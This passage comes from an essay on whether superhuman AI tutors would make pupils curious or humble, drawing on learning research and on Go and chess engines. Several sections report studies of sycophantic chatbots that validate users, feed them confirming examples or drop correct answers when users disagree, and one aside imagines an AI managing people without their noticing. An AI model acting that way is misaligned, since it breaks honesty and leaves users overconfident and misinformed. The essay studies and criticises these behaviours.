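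In all these experiments, the adult left after the demonstration, so a child who suspected that the toy did something else had to play with it to find out. A pupil with an AI tutor can ask instead. If the tutor mentioned three more functions, the pupil might ask what they are, and if the tutor refused to say, the pupil could ask another AI, much as some Go students treat the engine as an answer sheet. Leaving something out therefore gives pupils something to explore only if exploring is easier, or more fun, than asking.

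### Whether pupils catch curiosity from a teacher

A teacher may also make pupils curious by being curious in front of them. The psychologist Susan Engel describes an experiment in *Children's Need to Know* (2011) in which an adult and a child dropped raisins into a fizzing liquid and watched them bob. Afterwards the adult either tidied up or dropped a sweet into the glass, saying she wanted to see what would happen. After she left the room, children who had seen her try the sweet were more likely to experiment with the materials.

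A superintelligence probably could not honestly do the same. It would already know what happens to the sweet, and pretending not to would carry the same risk as pretending to struggle with fractions. If it is curious about anything, it might be curious about questions at the limits of its knowledge, but few ten-year-olds could follow those. The pupil is probably the most promising thing for it to wonder about, since even a very capable tutor may not know what a particular child will try next, or why they think the raisins rise.

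Human teachers have an advantage here because a child could find out many things in an afternoon that the teacher doesn't know. Engel's other work suggests that teachers seldom use this advantage. When she and her students watched lessons, they saw only a few signs of curiosity in two hours of kindergarten, and often none in fifth grade. In a study with Randall (2009), Engel had teachers guide a child through the raisin activity. The child, who was in on the experiment, departed from the instructions to try something with a sweet. Teachers asked to help the child learn about science tended to take an interest, while those asked to help the child complete a worksheet tended to steer the child back to it.

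Heath assumes that human teachers now pass on curiosity, but this is some evidence that many don't, at least in school hours. It also suggests that the cause is often the task rather than the teacher, so an AI tutor built to get pupils through a syllabus could easily have the same fault. A school that handed the worksheets to AI might free its teachers to explore things like the raisins with pupils, though it might also decide it needed fewer teachers.

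Engel's result is hard to reconcile with the experiment on questions. Engel's adult seemed not to know what would happen, and her example encouraged children to explore. In the other experiment, a question from someone who didn't know the answer did not encourage exploration. This may be because Engel's adult tried something, while the other person only asked. A child can copy someone who drops a sweet into a glass, but an ignorant person's question gives them nothing to copy and no sign that the answer is worth finding. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different tasks and children of different ages.

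### Question-asking with AI

Studies of how AI affects the questions pupils ask are fewer and less conclusive. In 2025 Rania Abdelghani and colleagues gave 63 pupils aged 14 and 15 science problems and let them use ChatGPT as much as they liked. Many asked vague questions, accepted poor answers and didn't ask for clarification when they needed it. Their explanations of the science afterwards were often incomplete or wrong, even on topics they thought they knew well. Pupils who were better at monitoring their own understanding asked better questions. The study had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show that AI made pupils less curious, and teenagers may ask their teachers vague questions too.

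An earlier experiment by Abdelghani's team had a more encouraging result. The team used GPT-3, a much weaker model than any pupil would use today, to write cues to help 75 children aged nine and ten think of questions about a text. Cues that pointed to one particular question worked about as well whether GPT-3 or people wrote them. Open cues from GPT-3, which could lead to several questions, worked better than either.

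These findings are compatible if AI's effect on curiosity depends on how it is used. The 2025 study used ChatGPT to answer questions, while the earlier one used GPT-3 to get children to ask them. Exam results in Bastani's experiment with GPT-4 depended on the same difference. But neither of Abdelghani's studies followed the children long enough to find out whether they asked more or fewer questions once they no longer had the AI. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026), a review of the field, argues that children whose classrooms value curiosity are more likely to use AI to pursue their own questions than as a shortcut. That is plausible, but testing it would require a trial across many classrooms.

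Getting a model to ask questions is easy. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) reports a small pilot that tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on 80 conversations with an opening for a curious question. The model asked a question in 1.2% of its replies when told to answer directly, 52.5% when told to ask if needed, and 83.8% when explicitly encouraged to be curious. The pilot did not test whether users found the questions interesting or useful.

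Users might not like AI tutors that ask questions instead of giving answers. British pupils kept getting questions from LearnLM after they had had enough, and a child who wants to know why the sky is blue may not want another question in reply.

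## What a far superior teacher does to humility

Heath expected humility to come even more easily than curiosity, because people would feel small beside a superintelligence. Heath had already felt small when one of Anthropic's models produced a flawless diagram of a complicated subject from two prompts. Heath compared the feeling to driving past a lake in a national park and wanting to worship. Later in the essay, Heath fears that people might actually worship a superintelligence and take its guidance as "peasant-worshippers in a ritual" instead of learning from it.

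"Humility" can mean at least three things here. Psychologists who study intellectual humility mean admitting the limits of what you know, which Porter (2025) notes is easier in some situations than in others. Humility can also mean feeling small, as Heath did at the lake, or submitting, as worshippers do when they stop questioning what the superior being tells them and stop refusing what it asks. People can do any of these without the others. A surgeon with an enormous ego may check every diagnosis twice because she knows how often diagnoses are wrong. A peasant may kneel to the king and remain as stubborn as ever about when to sow barley.

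Heath's hopeful argument therefore needs a further premise, that people who feel small also notice more of their own mistakes. A pupil may feel tiny beside a machine that has proved the Riemann hypothesis and still never doubt her way of adding fractions, because the proof has no bearing on fractions. The fearful argument needs a different premise about what would make pupils submit, since people feel small beside mountains without obeying them. Heath quotes Machiavelli's advice that a ruler is safer feared than loved, but Machiavelli's prince could punish people. An AI tutor could do so only if someone gave it control over something pupils need, such as their grades. Pupils might also submit without any threat if they relied on the tutor so much that they no longer trusted themselves to disagree. Believing a tutor because it is usually right isn't submission, as long as pupils can still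 ask why and decide what to do with the answer.

### Awe at nature and at machines

*Awe and humility* (Stellar, Gordon and colleagues, 2018) tested whether awe makes people humbler. Friends rated people who often felt awe as more humble. In one experiment, some participants watched a two-minute video that zoomed out from Earth across the universe, while others watched one about building a fence. They then had two minutes to write about their strengths and then their weaknesses, as if to someone they had just met. The group that had watched the universe video listed fewer strengths. Stellar adds in a summary for SPSP, *Awe Can Cultivate Humility*, that people feeling awe gave other people, luck or God more of the credit for their successes. In another experiment, in which people looked at an expansive view, Stellar and colleagues found that feeling small accounted for the link between awe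 and humility.

However, people who watched the universe video listed no more weaknesses than those who watched the fence video. They boasted less, which fits feeling small, but if they had become more aware of their limits, they should presumably have named more of them. Bertrand, Kimmel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 94 students at McGill University in *A Replication Study to Evaluate the Effects of Awe on Humility* (2024). Awe averaged about 5.0 on a seven-point scale after the universe video and 2.1 after the fence video, but the balance of strengths and weaknesses hardly differed. This result isn't decisive, because the main comparison left out students who had listed no weaknesses, some of whom ran out of time. With the remaining 70 or so, a study would miss an effect as large as the original more than 40% of the time.

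Awe can also be unpleasant. For a psychology thesis, Hanna Negami showed 116 people videos of natural phenomena. Pleasant and threatening awe both made people feel smaller, but threatening awe made them feel more powerless and afraid. Threatening awe sounds closer to the experience of Heath's peasants than to Heath's own at the lake.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) measured awe at AI in one of the studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. They gave 1,000 people a 17-question test about AI and asked how far they agreed with statements such as "I have goosebumps and gasp". Each extra correct answer was associated with 0.14 points less awe on a seven-point scale, or about 0.7 points less for five extra answers. People who knew less about AI were also keener to use it, although they thought it less capable and feared it more.

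Awe at AI therefore doesn't seem to come from a high opinion of what it can do. Tully and colleagues think it comes from not seeing how AI does things that appear to need human qualities, which makes it look like magic. If so, schools could reduce the awe by teaching pupils how AI works, but perhaps nobody will understand a superintelligence well enough to explain it.

A superintelligence might also be too different from people to make them feel small. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes an experiment in which people saw an emotional, dancing robot. Afterwards, they saw other humans as less human if the robot's abilities were about human, and as more human if its abilities were far beyond human. Few people feel humbled by a crane, and pupils who grow up with superhuman tutors may not feel humbled by them either.

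### When the answers are always at hand

Easy access to answers can make people think they know more than they do. In 2015 the psychologist Matthew Fisher and two colleagues reported nine experiments on internet searches. Some people looked up questions such as how a zip works, while others received the same answers without searching. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated subjects with no outside help. The people who had searched rated themselves higher, even when their searches had turned up nothing useful.

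*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the effect. It also found that people who only saw a list of search results with short previews before reading an explanation became as confident as those who had searched. The previews apparently made the explanation feel familiar. A chatbot that gives one answer with no list might therefore inflate confidence less, though it may raise it in other ways.

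In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 Americans answer 20 reasoning problems from the US law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem. Afterwards they estimated how many they had got right, how many ChatGPT would have got right alone, and how many they would have got right without it. For comparison, the researchers ran ChatGPT alone on the problems and used the score of an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had worked without AI.

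| Problems right, out of 20 | Participants' estimate | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| People without ChatGPT | 11.6 | 9.5 |

Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers (77 out of 100) as in their right ones (82). The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most, but this pattern, known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, disappeared in the researchers' statistical model of the AI users. People with more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. A second study, of 452 people, had similar results even though it paid participants for judging their scores accurately.

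Much of this overestimate may come from too much faith in ChatGPT rather than vanity. Participants thought ChatGPT alone would have outscored them, and they overestimated its score by about four problems. If they had used a superintelligence that solved all 20 problems, anyone who copied its answers and claimed a perfect score would have been right. A better AI would therefore correct this mistake without making anyone more self-aware.

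It would not correct people's beliefs about what they can do without help. If the participants resembled the earlier sample, those beliefs were also about two problems too high. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) explains why such beliefs may be hard to correct. A novice with AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, because some of the competence is in the system, so the quality of the work no longer shows how much the novice knows. Pupils who can't do fractions have usually found out by getting them wrong, but they wouldn't find out from homework that a superintelligence had done perfectly for them.

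Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most participants rarely wrote to ChatGPT more than once per problem. They often pasted in the question and accepted the answer. Da Silva Fernandes, the lead researcher, suggests that the AI could ask users to explain their reasoning, which would show them what they hadn't understood. An ordinary exam without AI would also show them this.

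### Flattery

A tutor can also make pupils overconfident by agreeing with them. AI researchers call this sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans talked to a chatbot about gun control, or about cats and dogs. The researchers instructed some chatbots to validate the person's opinion and others to question it. Validation made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and questioning did the opposite. Flattering chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. People preferred these chatbots and considered them unbiased, but thought the ones that disagreed were highly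 biased.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that an agreeable chatbot can mislead even a perfectly rational person without saying anything false. Suppose pupils see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to work out the rule behind them. It is either "even numbers" or "even numbers going up in twos", and they think these equally likely. Suppose also, to keep the sums easy, that one in ten sequences of even numbers goes up in twos. A pupil guesses "going up in twos", and the chatbot obligingly offers 8, 10, 12. If she thinks it picked a random example of the real rule, she should now be

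1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 91%

sure that she is right. After another such example she should be 99% sure.

In a class of 100 pupils, suppose half guess "going up in twos" and half guess "even numbers". All 50 who guessed "going up in twos" become 91% sure of it. The other 50 get random sequences of even numbers, which fit their guess. About 45 of them see a sequence that doesn't go up in twos and become certain of "even numbers", while five see one that does and become 91% sure of "going up in twos". The average belief in "going up in twos" is 55 × 0.91 / 100, or 50%, the same as before. The class has learned nothing on average, but every pupil is now at least 91% sure of a rule. If the real rule is "even numbers" and the chatbot had used it to generate every example, whatever the pupils guessed, 90 of the 100 would have known the answer after one example.

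Batista and Griffiths proved the general version of this result and tested it with 557 people, who tried to find a rule for three-number sequences by talking to OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and how confident they were in it, and the chatbot gave them a new sequence between rounds.

| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
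|---|---|---|
| Showed random even sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chose sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the participant | 11.8% | – |
| Chose sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 did about as badly as when it was instructed to confirm people's guesses. Most people who saw random number sequences didn't find the rule either, but their confidence fell sharply, so they at least learned that they didn't know it, which is intellectual humility. The exact fall in confidence is uncertain, because 16% of this group left before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

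Sequences chosen to contradict a person's guess worked less well than random ones, perhaps because people could swap one wrong rule for another. For example, 2, 8, 14 rules out "going up in twos" but still fits "going up in equal steps". A tutor that could predict the next wrong guess would presumably choose better sequences, and a superintelligence should be good at such predictions.

People whom the chatbot praised found the rule at least as often as those whose chatbot had no special instructions. Rathje's third experiment separated validation from one-sided facts in political conversations, and found that the facts made people more certain while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A company that stopped its tutor from gushing might therefore remove the praise that pupils notice without removing the one-sided facts that mislead them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026)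 also reports that a more flattering chatbot raised certainty by 0.17 to 0.20 of a standard deviation without making people more accurate.

Flattery from an AI can make people much less willing to apologise after a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people discussed a conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the published version covers 2,405 participants and that models approve of what users did 49% more often than humans do. One conversation with a flattering model reduced willingness to apologise or put things right by up to 28%, and telling people that the reply came from an AI made no difference.

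Flattery could also affect which teachers students choose. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an AI that supports users' views with a neutral one and finds the effect stated in its title. A pupil used to a tutor that always agrees may find a human teacher's corrections hard work.

### Learning humility from a teacher's mistakes

Suppose a teacher writes 7 × 8 = 54 on the board and a pupil says it should be 56. The teacher works it out again, thanks her, corrects the answer and carries on with the lesson. The class has seen someone who knows far more than they do check a pupil's correction and accept it.

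*Teachers' intellectual humility benefits adolescents' interest and learning* (Porter, Leary and Cimpian, 2026) reports two experiments with 767 undergraduates. Students expected to be more interested in a class, and more comfortable admitting confusion or mistakes in it, if the teacher admitted their own in describing the class. Merely recommending humility to students worked less well. The humble teacher's description also made students expect more acceptance from the teacher and a stronger sense of belonging with their classmates, and made them less inclined to think that failure hurts learning.

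These students were only imagining a class, but Porter and colleagues also surveyed 411 high-school students about their real ones. Students who saw their teachers as humbler were more interested and engaged, especially young women. This could partly be because students who enjoy a class think better of the teacher. But teachers' humility also predicted changes in grades over time, through students' own willingness to admit what they didn't know. This is some evidence for Heath's assumption that human teachers pass on humility, at least when they show it themselves.

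Pupils can also pick up some humility without a teacher. The Conversation's *Teens don't know everything* describes an experiment in which teenagers read an article about the benefits of either intellectual humility or certainty, and then heard that they had failed a set of questions. Of those who had read about humility, 85% chose to take a tutorial on the subject, compared with 64% of the others. An AI could easily hand out such an article, although one decision soon after reading it is weak evidence of lasting habits. In *Developing intellectual humility in middle and high school students*, Porter and Valant (2026) recommend that teachers model humility and reward curiosity and exploration in class.

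An AI that is seldom wrong would have few mistakes to admit. LearnLM's drafts contained about one factual error per 720 messages. At 20 messages a day, a pupil would see one about every seven school weeks. If a better tutor made one error per 10,000 messages, a pupil would see one less than once every two and a half school years, and would still have to notice it. The tutor could make mistakes on purpose, but that would be as risky as pretending to struggle.

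A far superior teacher would have more reason to be humble if it also admitted mistakes about the pupil. LearnLM's human tutors made roughly 80 times as many edits for pacing as they found factual errors. When an AI tutor assumes that a child forgot to carry the one, the child can say, "No, I carried it, I just can't read my own writing." The child knows better here, so the tutor can honestly accept the correction. A superintelligence would presumably misread pupils less often than LearnLM did, but it could still tell them how sure it was of its guesses about them and let them see when it was wrong.

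A human teacher who accepts a correction also risks embarrassment, since thirty teenagers may remember the mistake for the rest of the year. An AI runs no such risk, and models have tended to apologise too readily. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues in which models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. A pupil who insists that 7 × 8 is 54 and gets an apology has learned that insisting works. The teacher at the board checked the sum before accepting the correction, and an AI tutor would have to do the same to set a good example.

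### A humble superintelligence and a virtuous one

In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) writes that developers could probably make a superintelligence humble. He compares such a system to a professor teaching Kant to undergraduates. The professor knows far more than the students and could win any argument with them, but can still accept that a student may be right about some passage. Imagining an equally expert philosopher who disagrees helps the professor stay humble, and a superintelligence could likewise imagine another superintelligence with a different view.

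Schwitzgebel's main aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction, so the proposal also covers how such an AI should act. It should be cautious, taking a small step and waiting to see how others react before taking the next. It should also be multilateral, seeking the support of humans and of differently designed AIs. If agents act alone, one mistaken agent can be enough to cause a disaster. If 100 independent agents each have a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that some drastic act is for the best, and any of them can carry it out, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

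The Kant example works less well for arithmetic. Experts disagree about Kant, but an AI that treated 7 × 8 = 54 as an open question would be polite rather than humble. Imagining a rival superintelligence also gives the AI a reason to doubt itself, but no particular reason to listen to a pupil. Jared Harris, a commenter on the post, suggests a better approach for teaching, which is to take the student's side and look for a way the comment is true or at least illuminating. A tutor can do this even with a wrong answer, since most wrong answers have reasoning behind them.

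Harris is warier of another of Schwitzgebel's models, a Daoist superintelligence that values humans roughly as a nature lover values wild animals. He thinks it might come to preserve people against their wishes or manage them without their noticing, and Schwitzgebel is inclined to agree. It would also be an odd teacher, since nature lovers don't generally want wild animals to learn anything from them.

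Heath hopes for a virtuous AI rather than just a humble one. If people try to give AI "something of our better selves", it may treat them well once it is more powerful than they are. But Heath doubts that a virtuous AI would make its students virtuous, and says the two "may be logically disconnected". This doubt seems justified, since a patient butler can have a rude employer and may even make him ruder by never objecting. Virtue passes from tutor to pupil only if the pupil copies the tutor or the tutor asks for good behaviour in return, and an AI that is only kind might not bring about either.

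Heath takes the idea of a virtuous AI from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to support people's independent thinking, avoid flattery, and encourage only reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who wants working code may not want a programming lesson, but someone who has said they want to improve might. In its 2025 Model Spec, a similar document, OpenAI likewise told its models to help users rather than flatter them.

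These are sensible rules for a tutor, but a fourteen-year-old with a worksheet may sincerely endorse being given the answers. The rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them, since GPT-5.1 still gave people examples that fitted their guesses. Batista and Griffiths suspect that training on users' ratings is partly to blame. Pupils may not complain if they are like the people in Rathje's experiments, who thought the flattering chatbot was the unbiased one.

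## What happened to human teachers in Go and chess

Engines have been stronger than every human at chess for about twenty years and at Go for about ten. Many serious Go players study with KataGo, a free engine that shows how many points a bad move lost, whether a champion or a beginner played it. Anyone with a computer can have their games corrected by an engine far stronger than any human teacher, yet human teachers still find pupils.

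### How far ahead the engines are

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By 2009 a program on a mobile phone could win a tournament against strong masters. Programs took longer to beat top players at Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. Fortune (2016) reported that experts had thought a program was at least a decade away from beating a professional, until Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, three games to none.

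The gap between humans and AI is easier to see in Go than in most subjects, because a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. Two extra stones are worth about 18 points, and at the top level a one-point mistake is almost serious. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher and streamer, told the game designer Frank Lantz that the Chinese engine FineArt gives professionals two stones in casual online games and still wins about 90% of them. Morse also thinks that KataGo is within about 14 points of perfect play, which would mean that no superintelligence could be much better at Go than KataGo is.

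In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean who has dominated Go since about 2020, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. He lost the first on 17 July, won the second by 4.5 points on 19 July and won the third by 11.5 on 21 July. *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* (이, 2026) reports that Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo ran on four graphics cards and had to move within 20 seconds.

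Morse blames the first defeat partly on nerves. KataGo's first move was so odd that Shin thought the engine was trying to exploit him, so he played too cautiously and later felt forced into a fight he couldn't win. In the second game he used a long opening sequence he had memorised with KataGo's help. It filled a corner of the board and left less room for anything to go wrong. In the third he deliberately gave up points to keep the position simple. He started about 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, so KataGo gained only about seven points on him.

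According to Live in the Future, Shin said afterwards that copying AI moves had led him into heavy fighting and easy losses, and that the series had taught him to build the board in his own style. He told 김 (2026), in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, that he didn't think he had beaten AI, and that a human at their best could still hardly hold out against it without a handicap. He sees AI as something to understand rather than imitate.

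Shin's chance of winning each game is probably above 10%, but three games are too few to show by how much. A professional with a 10% chance would win at least two out of three about 3% of the time, and one with a 30% chance about 22% of the time. KataGo also had two advantages switched off, the ability to calculate during Shin's turns and the more aggressive mode its developers built for handicap games. The sponsors plan a match against a stronger version next year.

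### What players have learned from engines

Shin advises against imitating AI, but he has studied it very closely himself. His moves match an engine's first choice 37.5% of the time, against an average of 28.5% for professionals, according to Live in the Future. Every morning he opens KataGo, looks at the blue spot that marks its top move, and rearranges the stones to work out why the engine chose it, according to MIT Technology Review reporting cited in the same article. He has called this almost an ascetic practice. But he first learned Go from his father, who ran a Go school in Busan, and he turned professional at 12, about four years before AlphaGo beat Lee. His career therefore doesn't show how good a player would become with an engine as the only teacher.

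Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used an engine to judge more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they compared the player's chance of winning afterwards with the chance after the engine's own choice. The quality of professionals' moves had changed little for decades, but it rose soon after superhuman engines appeared. Players also made more moves not found in earlier recorded games, and these new moves were more often good ones. Shin and colleagues suggest that engines encouraged players to break with tradition and explore.

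The second finding, that novelty in the game records increased, could mean that players are having more ideas of their own or only that they are copying AI programs. A move that a professional learned from KataGo still counts as new if no human has played it before.

Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied who gained most, using about 750,000 professional moves from the years around the release of a strong public Go engine. After its release, players made fewer and smaller mistakes and matched the engine's moves more often. Younger players improved more than older ones, perhaps because they had fewer habits to unlearn. Weaker players gained more than stronger ones, the opposite of what happened with Gemini in Sierra Leone's maths lessons. But even the weakest professionals are very good at Go and highly motivated, so this is weak evidence about struggling beginners.

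Choi and colleagues found the largest improvement early in the game, which has led to a dispute about whether players have learned anything beyond openings. A Go teacher who re-analysed the data behind the 2023 study concluded that all of the improvement comes in the first 60 moves, when players can repeat what they have memorised. In a game as long as Shin's third against KataGo, which lasted 221 moves, that would be only about the first quarter.

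One reply is that one would expect study to help most with openings, whoever the teacher is, because the same positions recur. By move 100, the players are nearly always in a position that nobody has seen before. Morse also says that professionals now memorise fewer long sequences than they used to and try to learn the principles behind an engine's openings. But one test of understanding is whether people can apply an idea to a new case, and the middle of a Go game consists almost entirely of new cases. If professionals had understood why the engine's openings work, that understanding should have helped them somewhat at move 80. The evidence so far is consistent with professionals having become much better at openings, which they can rehearse, and hardly any better at the rest of the game.

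Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka found something similar when they studied the spread of early chess computers, which were much weaker and reached some players years before others. The computers helped people improve, mainly by standing in for human training partners when these were scarce. But players who trained with them didn't learn to exploit the mistakes that human opponents typically make, because the computers made different ones. A human teacher who has lost to the kind of opponents a pupil will face may still know something useful that an engine's analysis leaves out.

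Engines have clearly helped people who had no good human teacher. Morse used to think that an ambitious American would have to go to Asia to find enough strong players to learn from, but now asks KataGo at home the questions those players would have answered. According to MIT Technology Review's 2026 report, AI has also given women wider access to high-level training. A woman left out of a study group can still have an engine analyse her games. *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) reports that in 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament. Her success could have many causes, but the argument about access is convincing without her example.

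The cost has also fallen greatly. AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips in 2016. Digital Today describes a demonstration ten years later in which Lee played an engine running on one small machine and judged it hard for humans to beat. Heath's assumption that ordinary people could afford a superhuman teacher already holds, at least for Go.

### Learning with the answers on the screen

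Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, has not enjoyed the change. He has said that he learned Go as an art, a work that two people make together. In a 2024 interview, reported in Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he said that AlphaGo lacked the rhythm of human games. He also compared learning Go from AI to looking at the answer sheet.

Morse uses the same comparison but thinks it fits weak players better than strong ones. Morse took up Go after AlphaGo beat Lee, when there were no strong public engines yet. After losing a game, Morse would guess which move had been bad and try something else next time, without knowing whether the guess was right. Weak players now check with KataGo and become far too sure that one move was wrong and another right, though they couldn't say why. Players who think the game has an answer sheet also get frustrated when they can't find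 the answer. They have much the same reason to stop exploring as the children who were taught about the squeaking toy.

Strong players can ask the engine better questions. Morse might suspect that a different move would be worth half a point more, try it in KataGo, and find that it loses three points. A beginner would see the same kind of number, but Morse made a prediction first and now has to work out what was wrong with the theory. In commentaries on his championship games, Shin Jin-seo has even pointed out moves KataGo recommends that he believes are errors.

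He could well be right about some of them. A few years ago researchers discovered that KataGo misjudged certain groups of stones that encircled others, and the trick for exploiting this was simple enough for people to use. Its developers have since trained it on such positions, and Morse says the trick no longer works. But a beginner can't tell a move too deep to understand from one of the engine's rare mistakes, and so has to either trust the engine or ask a stronger player.

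The most detailed account of how AI affects lessons comes from a teacher who joined an online Go school in 2020. The school ran a practice league with no prizes and no effect on official ratings, so the teachers hadn't expected cheating. Soon some students were playing better than the teachers. The teacher now estimates that about half of the students used AI in at least one game and one in ten used it all the time.

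Most players who confessed to cheating had not planned to. They got stuck on an annoying move and looked at the engine, which was already running on a second screen. Others were afraid of seeming incompetent, and some used the engine to reject any move that lost more than a certain number of points. The players generally felt that they were still in charge of the game and still improving, much as people overestimate their own ability after searching the internet or using ChatGPT.

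This made teaching very difficult, because a teacher reviews a game to find out what the student was thinking, and a move copied from an AI doesn't show that. The teachers were reluctant to accuse anyone, so they would remark drily that some games were too good to review. These are one person's estimates and memories, and the students who confessed may not be typical. But the story fits what happened in Bastani's experiment with unrestricted GPT-4. Some of these students copied moves even though they had no grades or worksheets, had chosen to learn Go, and had presumably paid for it.

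The same teacher noticed that cheating almost disappeared from important online tournaments where players had to turn on a camera. A determined cheat could easily have got round the cameras, but a slight obstacle and the thought that somebody might be watching seem to have been enough to deter most people.

### What coaches do now

Good figures on how many people pay for chess or Go lessons are hard to find, so the evidence on demand is mostly indirect. Chess has boomed. Chess.com, the largest site for online play, reached 100 million members in December 2022, when phones could already run engines stronger than the world champion. Go has done less well in South Korea, where Myongji University decided to close its Go studies department, citing financial trouble and a shrinking number of players. Both games have superhuman engines, so the engines can't be the main reason one grew and the other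 shrank. Television drama, lockdowns and competition from video games probably mattered more.

People still prefer to watch humans play. The annual computer chess championship seldom has more than a few hundred viewers at once, although the chess is better than any human's. This preference keeps champions and commentators in work. It helps teachers only indirectly, by bringing in new players who want to improve, because people can enjoy watching a game without wanting lessons.

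The best players have kept their coaches. In 2024 Gukesh Dommaraju of India became world chess champion at 18. His team included Grzegorz Gajewski, a Polish grandmaster who led his preparation, and Paddy Upton, a mental coach known for his work in cricket. Neither could find better moves than a free program. An engine can find a good move in any position, but somebody has to decide which positions are worth a week of work and which of the engine's ideas the player could follow up without help when the opponent does something unexpected. A mental coach could also help with a problem like Shin's loss of nerve after KataGo's odd first move, whereas an engine's evaluation could not.

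When Gukesh was a boy, his coach, Vishnu Prasanna, kept him from using chess engines until he was about as strong as a grandmaster. This was guidance an engine would not have provided. Gukesh had to calculate for himself and live with being unsure. We can't tell how he would have played otherwise, and other champions of his generation grew up with engines. The method also depended on Gukesh, his parents and his coach all sticking to it, because anyone with a phone could get an engine's answers for free.

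South Korea's national Go team also still has a human head coach, Mok Jin-seok. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo*, an article from an online Go school, quotes him as saying that today's players have to "accept AI and make it their own". By September 2026 the same school was selling a course about the match, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). Anyone can put the three games into KataGo and see what it would have played at every move, so people who buy the course must want something else, probably an explanation of what the players were trying to do. The fact that the course was on sale doesn't show how many people bought it. But Lantz could also have run KataGo at home, and he went to Morse for an explanation instead.

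Teachers have therefore lost almost all their authority on which move is best. When a teacher and KataGo disagree about a move, hardly anyone believes the teacher, except in a few positions that a player of Shin's strength might recognise. The teachers who are still working explain the engine's moves, organise the league, look at how a student thinks and get them to play another game. None of this requires a Go teacher to play better than a machine, and most of it never required the teacher to be one of the best human players.

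### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Human teachers have this role partly because engines explain so little. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn new ideas directly from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers inside its network. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that were stronger along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along a worse line it had considered and rejected. Each pattern was a candidate for a concept, a feature of the game that AlphaZero uses to choose its moves.

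Most candidate concepts were of no use for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters. They first checked whether a concept was teachable by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept if the weaker version then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in other positions that involved it. Then they checked whether the concept was new by comparing how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and from human games could account for it, and kept it if the patterns from AlphaZero's games did so better.

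In the final test, four leading grandmasters first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, each an example of one of the concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the new puzzles than in the first set.

The study had so few grandmasters, and gave each of them so few puzzles (only a dozen or so per stage), that the exact gains mean little. It also had no group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to strange positions. But the result is still striking, because nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were, and the researchers had no names for them. The grandmasters had to work out each idea from a handful of examples, and they apparently managed it even though AlphaZero was a much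 stronger player.

This counts against the fear that a mind far beyond ours couldn't teach us anything. But the students were some of the best chess players alive, who could see several possible reasons for an unexplained move. A beginner shown the same positions would probably learn nothing. If new ideas from a superintelligence reached people this way, the few who could follow them would have to explain a lot to everyone else. The filter for teachability also removed any concept that a weaker program couldn't learn, so the experiment doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond human reach.

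### How well the comparison holds

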